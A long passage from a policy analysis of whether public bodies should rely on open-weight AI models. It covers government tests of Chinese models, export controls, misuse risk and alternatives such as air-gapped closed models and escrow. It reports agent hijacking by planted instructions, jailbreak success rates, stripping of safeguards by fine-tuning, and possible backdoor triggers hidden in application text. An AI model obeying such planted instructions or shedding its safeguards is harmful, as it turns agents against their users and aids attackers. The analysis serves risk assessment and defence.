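The developer could also have planted a backdoor, and no audit can rule that out. The ministry can limit the damage by keeping the machine offline and letting the model write summaries but not decide claims. An attacker would have to get the backdoor's trigger into the model's input, for example by putting a certain phrase in an application.

American and French models could have slants and backdoors too, but the ministry trusts some developers, and the governments that could pressure them, more than others.

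### What the American tests found

The fullest public evidence comes from CAISI, the American government's testing centre. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. (NIST is the standards agency that CAISI belongs to.)

CAISI tested the models as agents in a simulated environment and tried to hijack them with malicious instructions. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running the leading American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Hijacking is the greater concern for a ministry,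 since its own staff have little reason to jailbreak the model. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". His statement is a reason for some caution about them, but CAISI has since published results favourable to a Chinese company. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it controlled, much as a ministry would. It gave the model a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, and tried the best of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, none of which worked. Against attacks that an automated system had tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed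 American ones. DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 was therefore not inherent to Chinese models, and a ministry should rely on tests of the version it plans to use.

There is less evidence on slant. In November 2025 CAISI questioned Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages and measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and the model was barely censored in Spanish or Arabic. So an embassy that works in Chinese has more to check than a benefits office in Spain. Singapore would want the same test in Malay or Thai.

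The assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on censorship, and Moonshot has replaced Kimi K2 Thinking several times. The tests also measure agreement only with Beijing's positions, while a European ministry choosing between Qwen and Gemma might want to know how often each model's answers agree with Washington's.

In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek itself estimated the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

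Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public test of fixing bugs in real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 81%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The tasks are different, but developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or not. So the private result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work.

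CAISI's most recent tests of Chinese models measure hacking ability. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes CAISI's 17 September finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3 is also the newest Chinese model on NIST's list of evaluations. An immigration ministry can't learn from these tests how these models would summarise an asylum claim.

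### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. It also found that China spreads them to make other countries dependent. To support this, the chairs quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

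IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of these models summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. This is much like the benefits office's job, on a far larger scale. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one of Moonshot's, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

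The chairs compare this reliance to the case of Huawei, whose cheap network equipment American carriers bought despite early warnings. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs' own evidence suggests that models are easier to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model that is part of a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

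The comparison with Huawei equipment is more useful for the problem of identifying what to remove. An engineer can find a Huawei radio on a mast, but a model can pass through several companies under new names. A benefits office that buys a finished summarising product might be running a Chinese model without knowing it.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports 12 recommendations from the chairmen. They want an American programme to develop open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product and their origins. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

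Requiring a bill of materials seems worthwhile for any public buyer, whatever it thinks of China. Without one, an office can't tell which model to check for slant or which developer's next release it depends on. The ban is harder to assess. It makes sense for military planning, where even a small chance of a backdoor is too much. For an offline server that summarises forms, the remaining risk is mostly slant on a few political subjects, which the office can test for.

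### The case for using them anyway

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association of software companies, answered in early December. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports its argument that open-weight models benefit industries of all kinds, including by lowering AI costs. Software companies that build on cheap models have an interest in keeping them available, but so does a public body with a fixed budget.

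Price comparisons go out of date quickly, though. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model matched DeepSeek's best model for 35% less. By November 2026 the chairs conceded that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

The companies' practice is a better defence than the cost argument. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had not paid any. A developer has very little leverage over a company if it has no contract with that company, receives no money from it and has no connection to its servers. The committees also accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

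Defenders can also cite the Hugging Face break-in, where GLM-5.2 did work that leading American models refused to do. In a similar emergency, a public body might prefer to run a Chinese model if American models refuse to help.

None of these replies addresses the next version of a model. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

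### China's draft export controls

Beijing could also block the export of a model's next version. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, including 23 in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the AI entries include the core technology of large language models, AI agents, computing clusters, chip design and software that writes malicious code. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) concludes that the draft targets the strongest models. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that the list is not directed at any country.

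The draft treats a model differently depending on how a foreign customer gets it:

| How a foreign office gets the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or online service run by the developer | Outside the controls |
| Small model that runs on a phone or laptop | Outside the controls |
| Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Controls can apply, with easier licensing |
| Installed on the customer's machines by a Chinese company | Authorities can restrict it if it contains listed technology |
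| Open weights already public | Outside the controls |
| Open weights not yet published | Unclear; open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences |

This is nearly the opposite of what a public body that wants independence needs. It could keep sending its files to a service in China, which the developer can stop at any time, but might lose the chance to install a new model on its own machines. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, cut off online access but could not have affected a downloaded copy.

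Commercial and security motives probably explain the difference. An online service lets Chinese companies earn money abroad while keeping their technology at home. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry also wants to prevent misuse of AI that can write malicious software.

Technology already in the public domain is exempt, but a new model isn't in the public domain until somebody publishes it. It's unclear whether publishing it counts as an export. If it does, an automatic licence could be a formality, or it could let officials hold back a particular model. It's also unclear whether a model that is very good at finding software flaws, such as GLM-5.3, would come under the entries on hacking or the easier rules for open source.

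The ministries took comments until 15 November. Exporters have had to register transfers of listed technology, including licences for use abroad, since the day the draft appeared. Open releases have continued, and by Raschka's dates, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro around 4 November, nearly three weeks after the draft. But AsiaOne also reports that in July Chinese officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, so the final rules could be stricter in practice than the draft suggests.

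### If the releases stopped

If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, a ministry with Kimi K3.1 Pro would start about three months behind the best closed model. After a year, it would be about 15 months behind if closed models kept improving.

CAISI's scores for three Chinese models, each among the best open models at its release, give an idea of the practical effect of such a delay. A ministry that had frozen its model in January 2025 would still be using the one in the first column.

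| Share of tasks solved | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in real software | 25.4% | 56.2% | 75.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 72.6% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| Broad test of knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 87.5% | 89.3% | Not reported |

After 17 months, the frozen model would have solved a third as many software problems as the newest open one. On the broad knowledge test, it fell less than two points behind Kimi K2 Thinking in ten months, partly because scores were already near the maximum. These tests are public, so the later models may have been trained on some of the questions, and the real progress may be smaller.

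Summarising looks more like the knowledge test than the software test. In the MÖVE benchmark, a model from 2024 still tied for second place on summaries. A benefits office could therefore probably keep a frozen model for several years, provided it gave the model the text of any new law. An agency that defends government networks couldn't, because its attackers would be using newer models. Even the benefits office's model would gradually become easier to trick, as people found new hijacking attacks it wasn't trained to resist.

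It is more likely that only the Chinese releases will stop. The best American open model trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days, so if American developers kept up their pace, an American open model would match today's Kimi around the end of February 2027. Losing the Chinese models would then set public bodies back by about three months, and few would notice because they take so long to test and approve a model.

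Other American developers, such as Reflection, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, could fill part of the gap. Their models don't have to be the best to be widely used. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking better than OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at fixing software and answering science questions, but a month after release, Kimi had less than 5% of the downloads gpt-oss had at the same point.

Judging by MÖVE, European models could already replace Chinese ones for much ordinary office work, but none is an obvious substitute in cyber defence. According to Consensus Drift, no new national project announced between March and December 2025 chose a Mistral base model, while more European projects, such as Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM, trained their own models from scratch. If those projects keep publishing their weights, a Dutch or Greek ministry would have more base models to choose from, though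 probably weaker ones.

But no developer has promised to keep publishing weights. Consensus Drift reports that Alibaba is signalling a more closed approach to Qwen. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's Muse Spark model was unsuitable for open release "in its current form", after internal reviews had rated its chemical and biological abilities as high risk before safeguards were applied, but Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Fourteen of the 36 base models in the index came from Meta, so a different decision would have left many countries looking for a new supplier. As models get stronger, developers will more often have a good safety reason to withhold their weights.

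## Misuse of openly released models

A developer's main safety reason for withholding weights is that criminals can download released weights as easily as a ministry can. The institution that chooses an open model pays the costs of running it, such as staff and servers. But misuse harms other people, such as patients at a hospital where a ransomware gang has locked the computers, and they gain little from a benefits office's independence.

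### Why a release differs from an online service

After the Amazon researchers' report, Anthropic could add a filter to Claude Fable 5 for every user at once. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, can't do that for copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes weights can no longer detect misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, choose who has access or withdraw the model.

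An openly released model has its trained refusals, but further training can remove them, and most people don't need to do this themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed. People have made hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss, the open model OpenAI released in August 2025. Hosting sites can delete these versions, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere.

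If nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, its developer has a reason to wait and perhaps publish it later, because the developer can't take the model back once it is published.

Closed models can be misused too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that researchers have removed a closed model's safeguards through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. But a developer that runs the model itself has a chance to notice this and close the account. The same control lets a developer, or its government, cut off a ministry. Publishing the weights removes this control over anyone who runs their own copy, including both ministries and criminals.

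### Marginal risk

If someone commits a crime with an open model, the release didn't necessarily cause the crime, because the criminal might have used another model or none. The useful measure is the release's marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals break into 100 organisations a year using existing tools. A new open model comes out and they use it in 60 break-ins, but the total rises only to 104. The marginal risk is 4 break-ins a year, because the criminals would have managed the other 56 without it. If defenders' use of the model brought the total down to 98, the marginal risk would be negative.

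The risk added by a release is hard to estimate, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up. In the example, 18 releases that each raised the number of break-ins by 4% would roughly double the total, to about 203 a year. A developer that compared each model only with the previous release would never see a problem. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, therefore want developers to also review the cumulative trend.

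The harm a release adds also depends on how soon an equally capable model would have come out anyway. If a rival would have published one six months later, the release adds mainly the harm that happens in those six months.

### Cyberattacks

The best evidence comes from government institutes that test models on hacking tasks. AISI gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others meant for specialists with more than ten years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by about four months at every level of difficulty.

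The simulated company network in AISI's longer test has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to attack it. Kimi K3 got about halfway on average and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulation, which has no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers deliberately left open.

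Such attacks are also cheap. AISI estimates that a full attempt costs about $46 at list prices with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. A gang could attack a thousand networks with DeepSeek for about $1,200, although it did not get as far as GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 built from published security fixes. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords.

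The models' refusals did little to stop any of this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw without a stated criminal purpose. Defenders also build such attacks to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that always refused would be less useful to them. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 support the same conclusion.

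GLM-5.3's marginal risk was probably substantial when it came out, because other open models were worse at hacking and the closed models that were better had filters and monitoring. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models by about half a year, and defenders had already used part of that time. Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to vetted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. However, some hospitals may not have installed the fixes.

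### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is less direct, because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Those safeguards would offer little protection if a company published the model's weights, so what matters most is how dangerous the model is without them.

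*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to answer that question before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web during training. For hacking, they trained it on security contests that require breaking into a system. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level OpenAI classes as high risk in biology.

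Comparing gpt-oss with o3 helps show how dangerous gpt-oss is, but it reveals little about marginal risk, because criminals couldn't download o3 and strip out its safeguards. Other open models are a more relevant comparison. Özcan and colleagues report OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. They object that this standard shifts with every release and that no outsider oversaw the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

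CAISI later asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models did. CAISI scored whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct, so some of the extra detail may have been useless.

Even correct answers may not help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory.

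This is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. If 10% of novices could finish the tasks without AI and 20% with it, a trial that split 153 people evenly would fail to find a significant difference more often than not. The trial also doesn't show how much a trained biologist would gain or what newer models would do, and the best open models of December 2026 are more than a year newer than those it tested.

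The marginal risk of an open release is therefore much less certain in biology than in hacking, where a criminal needs only a computer. The biological risk could still matter more, because one successful attack might kill a great many people.

### Misuse that has happened

There are far fewer documented cases of misuse than test results. Bengio and colleagues consider it well established that people use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, but they found little systematic data on how often this happens. They also cite AI companies' reports that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. These findings are about AI in general and don't show how much open models contributed.

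*Beyond the Binary* mentions one case involving open weights, the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. It also reports that, as of July 2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats such an attack as a future event and makes nine predictions about how it might happen.

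The record of misuse is probably incomplete. A company can find misuse on its own service because it can see the requests, but nobody else sees what a criminal types into a downloaded model. Someone who receives a fraudulent email usually can't tell which model wrote it, if any did. The shortage of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that open models do little everyday harm. It is better evidence that they haven't yet caused a catastrophe, which would be hard to miss.

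### What developers can do before a release

The most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. If a model has never learned about a subject, an attacker can't recover that knowledge just by removing the model's refusals. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested this approach on open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the data can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training.

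They warn that filtering may also remove some of the model's useful abilities, while Tse and colleagues report no loss on unrelated tasks. Both can be true, since a lack of virology knowledge in a model would matter to a public health laboratory but hardly to a benefits office.

Filtering has other limits. If someone gives the model the missing documents, it can use them, so filtering probably hinders novices more than experts. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because a model that can find and fix faults in ordinary software has learned much of what an attacker needs. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

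Other researchers try to build safeguards so deeply into a finished model that removing them would take nearly as much work as training it again. So far this has mostly failed. Tse and colleagues describe methods that were meant to remove dangerous knowledge from models but only hid it, and a little further training brought it back. Tests can also make such methods look more durable than they are. A newer approach puts dangerous abilities in a separate part of the model, which the developer leaves out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

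In a staged release, the developer gives a few vetted groups access first and everyone else later. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai had security partners evaluate the model, then widened access to include an online service, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues present this as a practical example of staged release, but Fasano and colleagues got past the openly released model's safeguards most of the time. The stages may have given defenders some extra time. Staged release can prevent a dangerous release only if the developer is willing to stop when the tests go badly.

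*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release, which would set conditions in advance for publishing a model's weights, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Tse and colleagues base their tiers on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that surpassed them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only light checks.

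That comparison could understate the danger. Suppose the best closed model is very good at hacking, the best open model is a year behind, and a developer wants to publish one that is six months behind. The new model might look unremarkable next to the closed one, but criminals can't use the closed one without its safeguards. The release would advance the capabilities available to them by six months, which a comparison with other open models would show.

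### The case against restriction

Critics argue that restricting open models can leave everyone less safe. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, whose author advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the shortage of computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have the chips that AI needs. Many governments can't train their own models, so without open weights they would have to send their data to foreign companies.

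The paper argues that restriction moves the problem out of sight, and cites the chip trade as evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips over about eight months.

This is a strong argument against trying to ban models that are already public, but a much weaker one against withholding a new model. Smugglers could buy chips because Nvidia was selling them, but weights that stay on a developer's servers are not for sale. Someone might steal them, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Withholding a model therefore probably delays its misuse until a rival publishes something similar, which takes about four to seven months, based on evidence from hacking tests.

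Restricting open models also concentrates power, which makes a coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe more likely. An estimate of the marginal risk of one release can easily leave out this harm. Defenders would also have fewer options, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to help after its break-in. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt open models to their own systems.

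Nobody has measured whether open models help defenders more than attackers, and the answer probably differs between organisations. A software company that checks its code before every release gains a lot from a model that finds flaws, but a hospital that takes months to install updates may lose more than it gains.

For most models these arguments favour release, because the models add little to what criminals can already do. The case for waiting is much stronger when a model would be the first to give criminals a serious new ability. A few months of concentrated power seems acceptable then, as long as somebody uses the time to help hospitals and software companies prepare.

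### Adopting a release and causing one

Most public bodies never face that choice, because they only use models that others have already published. Suppose a benefits office downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026, a month after Moonshot published the weights. Criminals can already download the same model, and could still do so if the office deleted its copy.

The office then trains the model on its caseworkers' summaries. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so the office should test them again for its own staff's sake. Publishing the fine-tuned model would give criminals little beyond a better ability to summarise benefit claims. It could also expose claimants' data, but that risk concerns the office's own security. The office also adds to the demand for open models, which might encourage developers to publish more of them, but its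 share of that demand is tiny.

A government that pays for a new release is in a different position. Suppose it funds a model to defend its networks and requires the developer to publish the weights. The model is as good at hacking as the best closed models, while the best existing open model is six months behind. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

- Criminals use the model to break into 10 more organisations a month.
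- Defenders use it to prevent 4 break-ins a month, so the net increase is 6.
- After six months another open model would have given both sides the same abilities, so the release adds 36 break-ins in total.
- If each costs €1 million, the marginal risk is €36 million.

The result depends heavily on the second figure. If defenders prevented 12 break-ins a month, the release would save €12 million. The calculation leaves out biological misuse, where a small chance of a very large harm could outweigh everything else. It also assumes that rivals keep to their schedule, although a strong new open model might help them catch up sooner.

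Releasing a publicly funded model would add almost no risk of misuse if the model were no better at hacking or biology than existing open models. That is probably true of most national language models, which are meant to handle a country's language and laws well. The American open-weight programme that the House chairs want would be riskier if it tried to match the best closed models.

Purchasing rules fall in between. Suppose a large government buys only models with published weights, and this raises from 10% to 30% the chance that a developer publishes the hacking model. The rule then accounts for a fifth of the €36 million, or about €7 million.

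| What the public body does | What criminals gain | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads a model that is already public | Nothing they couldn't already download | Almost none |
| Publishes its own version, tuned for office work | A model no better at causing harm | Almost none |
| Funds a national model that is weaker than existing open ones | Very little | Very small |
| Buys only models with published weights | Possibly a model that its developer would have kept closed | Depends on how much the rule changes developers' decisions |
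| Funds an open model that is ahead of all others in hacking or biology | New abilities, months earlier | Possibly large |

A government that wants the hacking model for its own defence could first run it on its own machines, give software companies time to fix the flaws the model finds, and release the weights when other open models have caught up.

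## Ways to gain independence without publishing weights

A government that runs an unpublished model on its own machines already has much of the independence that open weights are meant to provide. The fourth premise requires only that the public body hold the weights. If a ministry could get the same independence through a private copy or a good contract, it could avoid adding to the misuse risks of new releases, and might get a better model.

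### Closed weights on the institution's own machines

Until 2025, public bodies could hardly buy a leading closed model to run on their own premises. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first such model, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI didn't offer on-premises use of their latest models. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that the disconnected version went on general sale that August. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singapore government agencies among the first users.

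*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of the product. One is fully disconnected and runs on Google-supplied hardware. The other can run on the customer's own hardware, but Google manages the software, so a benefits office could have the machine in its basement and still leave the updates to Google.

VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a third arrangement, which the American company Cirrascale announced in April 2026. The office can own the server, which has eight Nvidia chips, and keep it off the internet. The model exists only in working memory, so it disappears if the power fails, and it is held in a protected area that even the owner can't read. If anyone tampers with the server, it shuts down and has to go back to a supplier.

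This protects Google from theft, but it could hurt the office if its service is cut off. If Google has to help reload the model, a suspension order would take effect at the first power failure. New versions arrive through a brief private connection to Google or on a replacement server, so an order could stop those too. The office also can't inspect the weights or move them to another host.

Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* describes a flat licence fee for each server, which would suit a busy ministry but not an office that uses 6% of a server's capacity. Cirrascale also offers per-token pricing.

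*The classified frontier* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI representative and armed guards brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. They carried the weights by hand because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer has no outside connection. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that the model was running and that researchers from two other nuclear weapons laboratories could use the machine. OpenAI can't remotely switch off a model on an isolated network, but it can decline to supply newer models.

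Google plans something in between for Europe. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that Google will add Gemini to a cloud service that local companies operate. The operator could block updates and keep the system running for up to 12 months without a connection to Google. That is about 20 times as long as the June 2026 cut-off, though sanctions can last more than a year. Google hasn't given a launch date.

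American export rules can still apply to a closed model running on a disconnected system abroad, because their exemption for published software doesn't cover closed weights. An order could therefore stop the supplier from renewing a licence while the model still works. Meinhardt and colleagues also question how disconnected some of these systems really are, and note that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a "kill switch" because they depend heavily on American cloud companies.

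### Escrow

Software customers have long used escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's collapse. The supplier deposits a copy of its code with a neutral agent, who gives it to the customer if an event named in the contract occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. For a closed model, the supplier would have to deposit the weights and the serving software, and update the deposit whenever it releases a new version.

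In April 2025, Microsoft promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the right to use them if it ever had to suspend its services. But an AI service also needs the model's weights, and OpenAI owns the weights behind many of Microsoft's AI services.

If the benefits office had had an escrow agreement with Anthropic when the June directive arrived, an American agent would probably have had to obey the directive and withhold the weights. A Swiss agent might have released them, but only if the American government had already let Anthropic send them to Switzerland. The office would then have needed a suitable server, which it didn't have because it used the online service. The 18 days would have ended before it could buy and install one.

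Escrow works better when a developer goes bankrupt, because no government is trying to prevent the release and the office usually has some warning. Developers have a reason to refuse escrow, because every deposit is another copy that someone could steal. They might agree to deposit last year's model, but an office that can download an open model three months behind the best has little reason to pay for such a deposit.

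### Continuity, notice and fixed versions

Contract clauses are cheaper, and they are useful against unintended changes, such as when the court tool began to write "failed to recall". A fixed-version clause lets the court keep using the version it tested. A notice clause gives it time to test the next one, and a continuity clause requires the supplier to keep the service running or help the court move to a replacement.

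Many online services already let customers choose a dated version of a model and use it until the developer retires it. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. A court that needs three months to test a replacement would have to negotiate a longer notice period. The American government's standard AI clause shows that a large buyer can get notice and testing rights.

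The court would still have to trust the supplier that the version hadn't changed. A continuity clause is also weakest when a government orders the cut-off. Amazon and Microsoft have both promised to go to court to fight any order to suspend their European services, but Meinhardt and colleagues see these promises as an admission that American law still applies to the services.

### Several interchangeable suppliers

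An office can also keep two or more models ready and switch when one fails. The American government's USAi platform offers agencies models from several developers, and the Pentagon now buys from eight companies. Google sells a gateway that, as Sambi explains, chooses a model for each request based on cost, speed and accuracy. It can use Gemini or open models. An office that builds everything around the gateway could change models easily but might find it hard to leave Google.

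Two suppliers protect the office much less if the same government can stop both. Suppose each has a 5% chance of cutting the office off in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If four of those five percentage points come from government orders that would stop both suppliers, the chance is about 4%, 16 times as high. A second American supplier therefore adds little protection against US government orders, while a French supplier or an open model on the office's own server adds much more.

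The second model also has to be ready when the office needs it. In the earlier lock-in example, testing a new closed model, rewriting the prompts and repeating the fine-tuning cost €190,000. The office could keep the second model ready by having it also summarise 30 of each day's 300 files. Comparing the two models' summaries would also reveal some unannounced changes, because models from two companies are unlikely to start leaving out the same facts in the same week.

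### Weights shared among allies

Several governments could pay for one model and each keep a copy. Most of the proposals in a Stanford FSI memo don't go this far. In an "assured access" deal, the United States would promise an ally continued use of its best models in return for safety commitments. The ally would have only that promise, and the memo acknowledges that many countries don't currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Without trust, they would need a threat to hold the United States to its promise, such as withholding critical minerals, and they might be able to use it only once before American companies found other sources.

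The memo also discusses a "third stack", in which middle powers pool their purchasing power to build on open models and varied hardware. The group could keep its improved weights private. Its members would first have to agree on who pays and who may use the model, and the US government might offer individual members better terms to leave.

An ally with its own copy of a model would be free to run it but would depend on its partners for the next version. Britain is in a similar position with its nuclear missiles, which come from a pool shared with the US Navy. It can fire them without American permission but relies on an American base to service them.

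Sharing also increases the risk of theft. If ten governments hold copies and each has a 1% chance a year of losing its copy to a spy, the chance that at least one is stolen in a given year is nearly 10%. A theft would matter for a model that is unusually good at hacking, but hardly at all for a national language model.

### State-owned models kept private

Few governments have kept the weights of their national models private. Consensus Drift finds that 43 of the 50 government-backed language model projects in the Sovereign AI Index have published their weights or announced that they will. Three are clearly closed: Brazil's SoberanIA (at least at launch), Oman's Moein (for internal government use), and a Vietnamese pilot by Viettel (for administrative work). The status of the other four is unclear.

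Making a private version of someone else's open model costs much less than building a new model. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies own the versions they train with Palantir's Nemotron product. The agencies don't have to publish anything, but they can make these versions only because Nvidia published the original model.

A state model with unpublished weights gives a foreign supplier almost no power, but it gives the government a great deal, because nobody outside the government can compare the model with an earlier version or test it for political bias. This arrangement would be the easiest to abuse for a minister who wanted the benefits office's chatbot to praise the ruling party.

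### How the arrangements compare

The scores below run from 0 (worst for a public body) to 3 (best). They are rough judgements for a benefits office whose suppliers of closed models are foreign. The first table covers protection against the four channels of capture.

| Arrangement | Withdrawal | Restricted uses | Unseen changes | Switching costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights on own machines | 2: runs until the licence or hardware needs renewal | 1: licence terms and trained refusals remain | 2: the office can delay updates but not inspect them | 1: the office can't move its version |
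| Escrow | 1: an order can block the release | 0: no effect while the service runs | 0: the live service can still change | 1: the office can move the model, but only after release |
| Continuity, notice and fixed versions | 1: government orders override them | 1: terms stay fixed until renewal | 1: the office can't verify the version | 1: the supplier helps, but the tests start again |
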